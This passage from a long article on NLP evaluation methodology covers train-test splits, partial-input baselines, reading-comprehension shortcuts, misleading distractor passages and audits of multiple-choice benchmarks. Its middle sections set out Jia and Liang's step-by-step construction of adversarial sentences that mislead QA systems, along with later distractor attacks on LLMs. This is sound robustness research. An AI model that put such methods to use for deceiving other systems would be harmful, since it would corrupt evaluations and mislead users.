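| Detecting swapped words | 0.800 | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Translation quality (error) | 0.502 | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |
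| Predicting emojis | – | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classifying news | – | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits overestimated performance on all seven tasks. The hard splits often did too, the length-based version on five tasks and the Wasserstein version on four. Hard splits could also underestimate performance. On emojis, the system scored below random guessing on the Wasserstein split but somewhat better than guessing on new tweets. For emojis and news, testing on the longest texts gave higher scores than a random split, perhaps because longer texts contain more clues.

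The version of the tagger that scored higher on random splits did worse on the Xinhua text. That version had a final component, a conditional random field (CRF), that chooses the labels of a whole sentence together rather than word by word. On random splits the tagger scored 0.962 with the CRF and 0.952 without it. On the Xinhua text it scored 0.927 with the CRF and 0.930 without it, a statistically significant difference.

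This is weak evidence for a claim about rankings, though. Apart from the CRF comparison, Søgaard and colleagues tested one model per task, so they had nothing else to rank. They also concede that differences between annotators could explain the tagging results, which include the reversal. Their main evidence is about how high a score is, whereas Gorman and Bedrick asked which of two systems was better. Both papers can be right, because a random split may inflate every system's score by a similar amount without changing the ranking.

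To decide which split came closest to new text, Søgaard and colleagues averaged the squared gaps between each split's results and the new-text results. They got 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for length-based splits and 0.011 for Wasserstein splits, and concluded that Wasserstein splits predict new-text results best. But that average includes translation quality, which is on a different scale from the other measures. Without it, the length-based and Wasserstein splits tie at about 0.014, against 0.033 for random splits. Their figure for standard splits, 0.179, does not match their table, where the five tasks that have a standard split give about 0.05. One task, detecting swapped words, accounts for about half of the recomputed average for standard splits and between 65% and 77% of the other three, because scores on every split were far higher than on new text.

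Random splits overstated performance on new text, and hard splits, taken together, estimated it more accurately, but the results don't favour the Wasserstein split over a simple cut by sentence length. Søgaard and colleagues regard hard splits as a second choice for researchers who can't collect several independent test sets.

Their appendix also supports splitting data by time. They trained the headline writer once on news from 1994 to 1998 and once on a similar amount of news from 1999 to 2003, and tested both versions on news from 2004. On ROUGE-2, which rewards pairs of neighbouring words that match the reference headline, the model scored 0.161 with the older training data and 0.208 with the newer. Copying the input sentence scores 0.110, so using training data that was five years older removed about half of the model's advantage over copying. One small cause was that newspapers had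 begun to write "US" instead of "U.S.", and the model trained on older data kept the dots.

### Which split predicts rankings

Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, tried to settle the dispute by testing several models per task. They used morphological segmentation, the task of cutting a word into its meaningful parts ("avocados" into "avocado" and "s"), in 19 languages, ten of them indigenous or endangered. They first held out a test sample from each language's data. They split the remaining words 9 to 1 into training and evaluation sets, either at random or by the Wasserstein method, trained four models, and compared their results on the evaluation set and the held-out sample.

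When Liu and Dorr drew the held-out sample at random, the random splits predicted its scores to two decimal places, while the Wasserstein splits gave scores that were 0.03 to 0.08 too low. The random splits' accuracy is close to guaranteed, since random samples from the same word list resemble each other. When Liu and Dorr chose the held-out sample by the Wasserstein method instead, the Wasserstein splits were off by 0.09 on average and the random splits by 0.15. Each kind of split was better at predicting scores on its own kind of test, so it makes sense to ask what the future data will look like before choosing.

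The ranking results are more informative because random splits did slightly better in both conditions. The order of the models on the evaluation part matched their order on the random held-out sample in 91.47% of cases for random splits and 90.26% for Wasserstein splits. For the samples chosen to be distant, the figures were 78.67% and 75.79%. The differences are small, the task is narrow, and the "new" words came from the same sources as the old ones. Liu and Dorr also counted the two most common orders as the same because the two middle models were nearly tied. Still, this is the most direct test of the dispute so far, and it gives no reason to prefer hard splits for ranking.

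Another problem with hard splits is that there are many ways to make one. Larson and Shah (2026), in *Splytters*, collected 31 splitting methods in a software library, including grouped and Wasserstein splits. They compared ten of them with random splits on five text-classification datasets, using a simple classifier on fixed sentence vectors. The largest drop, 36.1 points, came on TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, with a method that cuts the data where the similarity between the two parts is lowest. The same method made no difference on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. A program could tell SST-2's training and test sentences apart almost perfectly, but they differed mostly in length, averaging 7.2 words in one part and 15.3 in the other, and the classifier did about equally well on short and long sentences.

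A test set that differs more from the training set is therefore not always harder, and the splitting method that produced the hardest test set varied by dataset. A researcher who reports a single hard split gives only one of many possible drops in accuracy. Larson and Shah advise using several splitting methods and publishing, alongside accuracy, a measure of how much the training and test sets differ. Their experiments did not test on new text, so they can't show which drop, if any, matches what a user would see.

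Some designers of data splits control for sentence length. *PMB5* (2024) studied the Parallel Meaning Bank, which pairs sentences in several languages with formal representations of their meaning. Its systematic split reduced the words shared between training and test data while keeping the distribution of sentence lengths similar in every part. Models still scored higher on a random split, and sentence length is unlikely to explain the gap.

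### Keeping related items together

The asbestos sentences came from one article, which is a reason to use a grouped split rather than a hard one. Van der Goot (2021), in *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits*, criticises Gorman and Bedrick's procedure because shuffling puts sentences from the same document in both the training and test data, which raises the scores unrealistically. The remedy is to decide what will be new when people use the system, label every item with its group, and keep each group on one side of the split.

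The effect can be very large, as shown by work on translating English questions into SQL, the usual database query language. Many questions lead to the same query apart from the names in it, such as "What states border Texas?" and "Which states border Massachusetts?" Older datasets split the data by question, so a test question was new but its query usually was not. *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2018) called this the question split and proposed a query split alongside it. The query split replaces the names in every query with placeholders, groups queries that then look identical, and randomly assigns each group, with all its questions, to training, development or test.

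The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a neural model that can copy words from the question into the query.

| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Question split | Query split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising (university courses) | 21.7 | 70 | 0 |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 100 | 4 |
| ATIS (flights) | 5.6 | 51 | 32 |
| Scholar (publications) | 4.2 | 59 | 5 |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 3.6 | 71 | 20 |
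| Academic (publications) | 1.1 | 81 | 74 |

To show how easy the question split can be, they also built a system that picks a query template from the training data and fills in the names. It can't produce a new query, so it scored 0 on every query split. On Advising's question split it got 80%, ahead of every neural system in the comparison. Academic is the exception in the table. Its 196 questions use 185 different queries, so the two ways of splitting divide the data almost identically.

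The ranking of the systems also changed. On GeoQuery's question split, the copying model was the best of the neural systems. On the query split it came fourth with 20%, while a system that had been second on the question split, with 66%, came first with 40%.

The question split is still useful when a dataset covers everything users will ask, because it tests whether a system can handle different wordings, which is already hard on some datasets. But a system that has learned from "What courses does Professor Smith teach?" and "What courses meet on Fridays?" should also be able to answer "What courses that Professor Smith teaches meet on Fridays?", and only the query split tests that. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues recommend reporting results on both splits.

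In the table, a query split is either passed or failed as a whole. Researchers who study questions over knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, use a finer division. Jiang and Usbeck (2022), in *Knowledge Graph Question Answering Datasets and Their Generalizability*, sorted test questions into three levels. At the lowest level, the test query combines relations and operations in a way that also occurs in training. At the middle level, all the parts occur in training, but not in that combination. At the highest level, at least one part never occurs in training. Only 7 of 1,000 test questions were at the highest level in the original split of LC-QuAD, a dataset of questions generated from templates.

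They then wrote a program to re-split existing datasets so that the harder levels had more questions, without new annotation. The share of held-out questions at the highest level rose from 0.7% to 14.4% in LC-QuAD, and from 7.8% to 26.8% in its larger successor, LC-QuAD 2.0. On the re-split LC-QuAD, TeBaQA, a system that maps each question to a known query template, fell to an F1 of 0.0 at every level, though some other scores rose. BART, the language model from the overlap study, scored lower on the re-split LC-QuAD 2.0.

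Part of such a change only reflects a new mix of questions. In LC-QuAD 2.0, the share of questions at the lowest level fell from 76.5% to 40.6%, which would lower the aggregate score of any system that does best on those questions, even if its score at each level did not change. Scores for each level are therefore more useful than the new total, but each level needs enough questions. The re-split version of QALD, a much smaller dataset, has only 14 questions at the lowest level out of 173 test questions.

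Grouping also matters when a developer holds back some training data to choose settings. If the test data contains only new hospitals or customers, development data that shares hospitals or customers with the training data favors the wrong settings. *Beyond IID* tested this on tabular data and found that models did better on average when the development data was split off by the same grouping or time order as the test data, though the models' ranking stayed the same.

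### Who gets to see the test part

No kind of split prevents researchers from tuning on the test part, and van der Goot argues that neural networks have made this more common. Researchers usually train a network over many passes through the data, score it on the development part after each pass, and keep the best version. Because the development part has already influenced the model, its scores are too high to compare variants fairly, so researchers use the test part instead. In a random sample of 100 papers from the 2010 and 2020 meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, half of the 2010 papers had run fewer than four new models on the test data, compared with only a quarter of the 2020 papers.

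If a test set supports only a limited number of evaluations before reuse makes its scores unreliable, then the more evaluations each paper runs, the fewer papers can use it. A limit of 1,000 evaluations would allow 250 papers that test four models each, or 100 papers that test ten. Nobody knows the real limit, and the studies of ImageNet and SQuAD found little sign of this problem, so the concern may be overstated.

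Van der Goot proposes a fourth part, the tune split, for choosing the best training pass. The development part is then left for comparing variants, and the test part for the final check. To recover the lost training data, a team can add the tune split to the training part for the last run. In a trial with two grammar parsers on nine languages, the extra part often led to different settings but never to a significantly different final score. The benefit comes during development, when researchers can study the model's errors on data that played no part in choosing it.

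Random re-splits do not solve this problem. If everyone uses the same twenty re-splits, researchers can overfit to those too. If every paper draws its own, a team can no longer compare its score with a published one and has to rerun the competing systems.

### When one split is enough

Rerunning competing systems takes a lot of computing. Gorman and Bedrick's second experiment took 240 training runs, with six taggers trained on twenty splits of each of two datasets. Flair alone needed a large computing grid, which they admit many researchers don't have. The Bayesian follow-up used 200 scores per tagger and dataset, which amounts to 2,400 runs. *Beyond IID* covers 11 models on 142 tabular datasets with up to 60 splits each, which took an estimated $50,000 and more than 16 years of machine time.

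In that benchmark, using only the first split of each dataset cuts the compute to about a ninth and gives a similar average ranking over all the datasets, because luck in the individual splits tends to cancel out. Rankings on individual datasets are less reliable. A subset of splits chosen to preserve those rankings takes about a fifth of the full compute, and its win rates per dataset were 2.3 times as stable as with one split. The benchmark uses tables rather than text, but the same reasoning should apply to any benchmark that averages over many datasets.

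Adding more splits doesn't help if they are the wrong kind. When the same benchmark's designers tried random splits on two datasets that call for grouped ones, the model rankings agreed only loosely with those from the grouped splits (Kendall's tau of 0.49 and 0.60, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). It makes sense to choose the kind of split before deciding how many to use.

A single split is least trustworthy when the results come from one small dataset. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares 96 versions of a system on E-DAIC, a collection of clinical interviews with an official test set. The version that did best in cross-validation came 20th on the official test, and the version that did best on the official test came 41st in cross-validation. Only one version ranked in the top five on both. The official test set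 also differs in kind from the training set, so some of the disagreement would probably remain even with more data.

One split is therefore reasonable for an average over many datasets, or for a wide lead such as Flair's over TnT. It is also enough for a researcher who only wants to place a new system among published scores, without making claims about small differences. Researchers comparing two systems with close scores on one dataset should use repeated splits, at least for systems that take little compute to retrain.

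All this assumes that the systems are trained on the benchmark. The pretrained models in *Beyond IID* only partly fit that assumption. They are trained beforehand, and the user supplies the benchmark's training rows as part of the input without changing the model further. A new split changes those rows, so the model's score can still change.

When a large language model answers the test questions without fine-tuning, there is no training set to change, so re-splitting only means choosing which items to count. An evaluator can run the model once on every item and compute the score for any subset, such as the longest questions or those from one source, from the saved answers. These scores measure how hard the items are for the model, but not how well it generalizes from one kind of item to another. If the prompt includes worked examples, the evaluator can redraw them to see how much the score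 depends on them, and should exclude any that share a document, template or query with the test question. Developers who fine-tune a model on part of a benchmark still need a proper split. A new split can't remove test items from text the model has already been trained on.

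## Checking whether reading-comprehension questions need the passage

A new split can keep the same question from appearing in both the training and test data, but it can't remove shortcuts, which are cues that give the right answer without the skill the question should test. Shortcuts mostly come from how people wrote or generated the questions, so they occur in both parts however a researcher divides the data. A system can learn a shortcut in training and use it to score well on the test.

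*A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from SQuAD. The question begins "Finding what helps to determine" and asks about types of geological fault. A sentence in the passage begins "Finding the key bed in these situations may help determine" and ends in almost the same words as the question. A program that matches the wording of the two sentences can return "the key bed" without understanding what a fault is.

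### Withholding the question or the passage

A partial-input baseline is a system given only part of the input. If it scores nearly as well as a system given all of it, the missing part contributed little. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, built two such baselines for each of five datasets. For the passage-only version, they kept each passage with its answer but paired it with a random question. For the question-only version, they randomised the passage. Where a system has to pick its answer out of the passage, they put the candidate answers at random places in gibberish. They then trained existing systems on the corrupted data without changing the systems' design.

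The first dataset, bAbI, has 20 tasks whose short stories and questions come from templates. The passage-only system got more than 50% right on 14 of the 20 tasks. On one task it got 100%, the same as the full system, which had both the passage and the question. On another task, the question-only system scored 91% and the full system 93%. On a third, the passage-only system scored 60% and the full system 39%, which probably means the full system had learned the task badly.

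Three of the other datasets use fill-in-the-blank questions. The Children's Book Test (CBT) gives 20 sentences from a story and removes a word from the 21st, with ten candidates to choose from. CNN removes a name from a summary line of a news article, and its makers replaced all names with codes so that systems could not use outside facts about famous people. Who-did-What removes a person's name from one news article and supplies another article about the same event. The guessing column below is 100 divided by the average number of candidates. SQuAD's scores are F1 and the others are accuracy.

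| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBT, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 | 10 |
| CBT, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 | 10 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 | about 4 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 | about 29 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 | – |

On CBT's verbs and prepositions, a weaker system scored slightly higher when given only the question than when given both the question and the story (55.7% versus 52.5% for verbs). This is unsurprising, since the rest of the sentence usually determines which preposition is missing. Kaushik and Lipton judged CNN the most carefully designed of the fill-in-the-blank datasets, but a system given only its passages still answered more than a third of the questions correctly, about ten times the rate expected from guessing.

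They called SQuAD unusually well designed. This is partly due to its answer format. An answer can be any stretch of the paragraph, so a lucky guess is rare. Several questions also share each paragraph, so a system given the paragraph without the question can't determine which answer is correct.

Another version of the test needs no retraining, because it removes words only from the test questions. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, did this with BERT, Google's 2018 language model. On Natural Questions, BERT scored 73.5 F1 with whole questions and 50.3 with only the first word of each. On SQuAD 2.0, a later version of SQuAD that adds questions the passage can't answer, it scored 22.8 with the first word and 49.5 with no question at all. The score is higher with no question mainly because the model then tends to predict that there is no answer,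 which is correct for the unanswerable questions.

Retraining on corrupted data shows whether the dataset contains a shortcut that a system could learn, while corrupting only the test data shows whether one particular system needs the missing words. Someone who publishes a dataset wants the first check, and Kaushik and Lipton recommend that every dataset paper report it. They suspect that some papers omit it because a dataset with unflattering baselines is harder to publish. Multiple-choice datasets also need a test in which the system sees only the answer options.

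### One misleading sentence

SQuAD's low partial-input scores rule out shortcuts that ignore the question or the passage. A system could still use both, but only to find the sentence that most resembles the question. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2020), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, cite a finding that more than 90% of SQuAD's questions need only one sentence of the paragraph, so this strategy could work on many of them.

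Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested systems by adding a sentence to the end of the paragraph. The sentence resembles the question but doesn't answer it, so the right answer stays the same. They built the sentence in four steps, illustrated with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
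2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list. In this case it is "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers separately correct the grammar, and three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the real answer.

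The procedure then tries every remaining sentence on the system and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. On 1,000 SQuAD questions, the average F1 of sixteen published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Jia and Liang analysed four of the systems. When the added sentence turned a right answer into a wrong one, the system had taken its wrong answer from that sentence 96.6% of the time.

People's scores fell too, from 92.6 to 79.5. Much of that drop comes from keeping the worst of up to five attempts, since anyone who answers the same question five times may get it wrong once. In a fairer comparison, which used one approved sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2 and the sixteen systems averaged 46.6.

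The ranking of the systems also changed. An ensemble of BiDAF models fell from third on the original questions to twelfth on the worst-case ones, while a single Mnemonic Reader model rose from seventh to first. A customer whose documents, such as contracts or product manuals, contain many similar statements would have chosen badly from the SQuAD leaderboard.

Training on such sentences helped much less when the test distractors were built differently. Jia and Liang retrained one BiDAF model on SQuAD plus automatically generated distractors, and its score on the altered test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they changed the list of fake answers and put the distractor at the start of the paragraph, the retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 for the model without the extra training. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and a few stock answers.

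Later models' scores still dropped, but by less. In Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, a small model called ELECTRA scored 86 F1 on SQuAD and 71 on the version of Jia and Liang's test that adds one random sentence. The 71 combines results on two kinds of items, since many in the test set have no added sentence. Chen and Tanrikulu counted 728 items with a distractor and 1,059 without. By exact match, the model got 45.3% of the items with a distractor right and 74.7% of those without.

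### Two-step questions with one-step answers

Each HotpotQA question comes with ten paragraphs, two that are meant to be needed for the answer and eight that are irrelevant. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. A reader is meant to find the reserve, learn that it protects bonobos, and then look up the bonobo's former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the answer there without reading about the reserve.

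Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested how often multi-hop questions can be answered without combining facts from different paragraphs. They built a version of BERT that reads each paragraph separately and returns the answer from the one that seems most likely to contain it. This model scored 67.08 F1, compared with 69.76 for the best system on the leaderboard at the time. They also gave 200 of the questions to graduate students, who scored 87.37 with all ten paragraphs and 82.06 with one of the two necessary paragraphs missing.

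The researchers then sorted 100 of these linked questions by hand. Only 27 needed both paragraphs. Another 35 had irrelevant paragraphs that were too easy to rule out, like those in the bonobo example, and 26 contained more clues than needed to find the answer. Eight were ordinary one-step questions, and four had faulty answers.

Replacing the irrelevant paragraphs with ones likely to mislead the single-paragraph model cut its score to 46.84. Retraining on paragraphs chosen the same way raised it to 60.10. As with the added sentences on SQuAD, the harder test set became much less difficult once a system could train on similar items. Part of the recovery may reflect skill, but the model can't have learned to combine information from two paragraphs because it reads only one at a time.

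The problem is smaller for questions that compare two things, such as which of two writers was born first. The model scored close to chance on the comparison questions that clearly require both paragraphs. A single HotpotQA score therefore averages over questions that test multi-step reasoning and questions that don't.

### Answers in the same place

In the SQuAD training set, 28,263 answers, almost a third, are in the first sentence of the paragraph. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, trained BERT on only those examples, and it scored 37.48 F1 on the ordinary development set. BERT scored 85.06 when trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples, so the small size of the training set didn't cause the low score.

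The biased model scored 85.81 on questions with the answer in the first sentence and 12.12 on the rest. If every answer in the dataset had been in the first sentence, a random split would have given the test set the same bias, and the leaderboard would have shown a score in the eighties.

Ko and colleagues made the skew extreme on purpose. With the full training set, BERT did almost equally well on both kinds of question (88.68 and 88.61), so their result doesn't cast doubt on ordinary SQuAD scores. Still, counting where the answers are before releasing a dataset is worthwhile and takes only a few lines of code. A skewed dataset may still be usable. During training, Ko and colleagues combined the model with a simple predictor based only on how often answers occur in each sentence, so the model gained less from learning the position itself. They removed the predictor for the test, and BERT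 trained only on first-sentence answers scored 81.64.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A shortcut specific to one dataset should stop working on another, so testing a trained system on other datasets checks for many shortcuts at once, including ones nobody has thought of. Sen and Saffari put five question-answering datasets in one format, trained a separate BERT on each, and tested every model on all five. NewsQA has questions about CNN articles. QuAC comes from conversations in which one crowdworker questioned another about a Wikipedia article. The rows are the training datasets, and the scores are F1.

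| Trained on | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 60.1 |

The columns are easier to interpret than the rows, because the test sets differ in difficulty. In every column, the model trained on that dataset did best, ahead of the next model by 12 to 25 points. Some of that lead is legitimate, because a model has to learn what kind of answer each dataset expects. Answers average 14 words in QuAC, for example, and two in TriviaQA.

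The performance that did carry over between datasets seems to come partly from word matching. When more of a question's words appeared in the passage, more of the five models answered it correctly. But when the question was unanswerable, more shared words meant that fewer models recognised that there was no answer. Transfer alone therefore doesn't prove that a system reads well, since a shortcut that works on many datasets will transfer too.

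Organisers can also test transfer through a competition. Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019), in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, gave ten teams six datasets for training and ranked their systems by average F1 on twelve others, six of which the teams could not identify beforehand. The winning system used newer pretrained models and scored 72.5, 10.7 points more than the organisers' BERT baseline. Teams could still tune on development data from the six test datasets they knew about, but they couldn't gain much by learning the habits of one group of question writers. A milder test changes only the source of the text and collects questions in the same way.

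### Language models of 2025 and 2026

Most of these experiments trained a system on the benchmark. A large language model usually answers without being trained on it, so the model has less opportunity to learn one dataset's quirks, and evaluators can't retrain it on corrupted data. Instead, they withhold the passage at test time. If the model still answers correctly, it may have used a shortcut in the question or recalled the answer from memory, and this test doesn't distinguish between the two.

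How well a model answers without the passage depends heavily on the dataset. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025), four small open models from the OLMo family correctly answered 2 to 6% of SQuAD 1.1 questions without the passage, but 52 to 56% of those in SQuAD 2.0, where "unanswerable" is often the correct reply. According to *MeMo* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash, a far stronger model, scored 41.80 without documents on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions based on Wikipedia, but 1.33 on BrowseComp-Plus, which asks for facts that are hard to find.

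Some benchmark developers test models without the passages before release. *CL-bench Life* (2026), which tests whether models can learn from documents about everyday life, reports that GPT-5.4's score fell from 19.3% to 1.7% without the documents. *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long case files, gave three models all 1,604 of its questions without the files and removed the 190 that several of them got right. The paper notes that these models' scores without the files on the remaining questions are low because of this filtering, so they can't serve as an independent baseline.

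The position of the answer in a long prompt matters less than it did, at least for large models. In an earlier study, GPT-3.5 lost more than 20 points when the document with the answer was in the middle. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave newer models 20 documents and moved the one with the answer between five places. In English, the gap between the best and worst place was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions for each place, a two-point gap could be mostly chance. Gaps were often larger in other languages, such as 6.2 points in Arabic for the very large DeepSeek-V4. Models that reason at length before answering scored nearly the same wherever the answer was.

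The other 19 documents were random ones from the same dataset, however, which makes them easy to dismiss. Misleading text is a harder test, and *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) had already found that it affected GPT-4. In Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), *Lost in the Noise*, a language model wrote a misleading passage for each question in eleven datasets. These are the scores on MuSiQue:

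| Model | No distractor | Random document | Misleading passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |

Of the four models, the one that scored highest without distractors scored lowest with misleading passages, and the lowest scorer became the highest. The pattern was different on SealQA, another question-answering set, where Gemini-2.5-Pro lost less than two points with misleading passages and gpt-oss-120b lost almost 23.

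All four models date from 2025, so later ones may do better. Lee and colleagues removed any distractor that might have helped a model, but a passage can also mislead by stating a wrong answer as fact. A model that takes its answer from such a passage has a different fault from one that matches words. Jia and Liang had people discard sentences that contradicted the right answer, then tested people on the altered paragraphs. Both steps would make a drop like Gemini's easier to interpret.

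## Checking multiple-choice questions for shortcuts and errors

A model can sometimes find the right answer to a multiple-choice question from the options alone. The choices-only test, a type of partial-input baseline, checks for this by showing a model the options without the question and comparing its score with random guessing, which averages 25% with four options and 10% with ten.

### Answering without the question

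In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question. They used each benchmark's training split if it had one. Otherwise, they trained on half the test items and scored the model on the other half.

| Benchmark | Guessing (%) | Options only, after training (%) |
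|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 |
| TruthfulQA, version 2 | 50 | 83 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and SuperGPQA has graduate-level questions from 285 fields. HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text, and GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of it. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. In its first version, a model could often find the answer by picking the odd one out of four options. The second version therefore has one right and one wrong option per question, but Qwen3-4B still chose correctly 83% of the time.

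A simpler method is to ask an existing model to answer from the options alone. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options for 1,000 questions from each of MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, and told them to use any strategy necessary. All 12 scored well above guessing, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC. Letting a model reason before it answered raised the choices-only score in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. On ARC, it raised GPT-5 Mini's score from 46.4% to 52.9%, and longer reasoning added little more.

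Training can greatly improve a model's ability to answer from the options alone. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B's accuracy without the question rose from 23% before training to 41% after. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that such results, with or without training, don't show that a model ignores the question when it has one.

### Is a high choices-only score a flaw?

Chandak and colleagues think multiple choice tests whether a model can tell a right answer from a few wrong ones, while people who use language models need them to produce answers. Producing an answer is usually harder than choosing one, and cues in the options make choosing even easier.

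Balepur and colleagues reply that it depends on how the model got the answer. They examined 180 explanations that three models wrote while answering ARC items without the questions. In some, the model relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In others, it tried to infer the question. Given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminum, a model guessed that the question asked for a renewable resource and chose trees. When the models guessed a question and got the item right, the guess had the same meaning as the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When they got the item wrong, the guess matched only 9% of the time on ARC and 13% on MMLU.

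A model that does this needs some of the knowledge the question is meant to test, since it has to know that trees are renewable. But its task is easier than answering without the options, because the options suggest the topic.

The written explanations may also not reflect how the models chose. Balepur and colleagues ran several checks, and in one, GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from the explanation more than 90% of the time. This makes the explanations useful evidence but doesn't prove they are accurate. A model that saw the benchmark in training could also recall the question instead of inferring it. The researchers couldn't rule this out, although none of the guessed questions matched the original word for word.

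Chandak and colleagues' finding that the options contain cues is largely compatible with Balepur and colleagues' finding that models often succeed without shallow ones. A high choices-only score is a reason for benchmark makers to read the items and the models' explanations. Some of the faults are easy to fix. One ARC item asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only these options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers changed that option to a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle, which was wrong.

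### Dropping the options

Chandak and colleagues prefer to remove the options. In their method, answer matching, the model under test sees only the question and writes an answer. A second model, which also sees the question, then decides whether that answer matches a reference answer. This comparison is easier than judging an answer without a reference.

They first tried it on MATH, where a program can check answers by rule, and measured each method's agreement with the program using Scott's pi, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does. A matching model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, reached 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. A multiple-choice version of the same problems reached only 0.26, mostly because the tested model picked the right option for problems it couldn't solve without the options.

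No program can check the answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA, so people graded 800 written answers on each benchmark. The best models for matching answers agreed with the graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Matching also cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when given options.

The main drawback is the loss of questions. Many make sense only with their options, as in "Which of the following is true?", and others have several acceptable answers. Removing both kinds cut the data by more than half and raised the share of science and technology questions. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher, for instance by giving several answers at once.

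On the questions that remained, scores on GPQA's hardest subset fell by more than 20 points. Several small proprietary models, including GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up in the ranking, while some open models moved down. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six models answered 150 news questions, once with five options and once with none. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70%, but the ranking stayed the same. All six models were commercial products, so this comparison could not show the shift between proprietary and open models that Chandak and colleagues saw. Removing the options lowered scores in both studies, but its effect on rankings probably depends on which models are compared.

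### An audit of twelve benchmarks

Shortcuts are only one of the things that can go wrong with a multiple-choice question. It may have two right answers, or unclear wording, or a copy on a website. Teachers have rules for avoiding such faults, and *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) urges benchmark makers to adopt them. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, turned that advice into an automatic audit with three checks:

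1. A program searches the web for the question and its answer, and a language model judges whether any result contains the item in the same or nearly the same words.
2. Three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) try to answer from the options alone and guess the missing question. The audit counts a shortcut only if most of them pick the right option and the guessed question differs in meaning from the original.
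3. Language models check the item against 19 writing rules from a rubric for nursing exams. The rules call for a single best answer, plausible wrong options and numbers in ascending order, among other things, and forbid "none of the above".

The researchers ran the audit on up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of items.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the questions | Found online | Solved from options alone | Shortcut | Two or more writing errors |
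|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Examiners | 45 | 49 | 9 | 64 |
| ARC | Examiners | 38 | 55 | 6 | 43 |
| SAT maths | Examiners | 24 | 38 | 21 | 25 |
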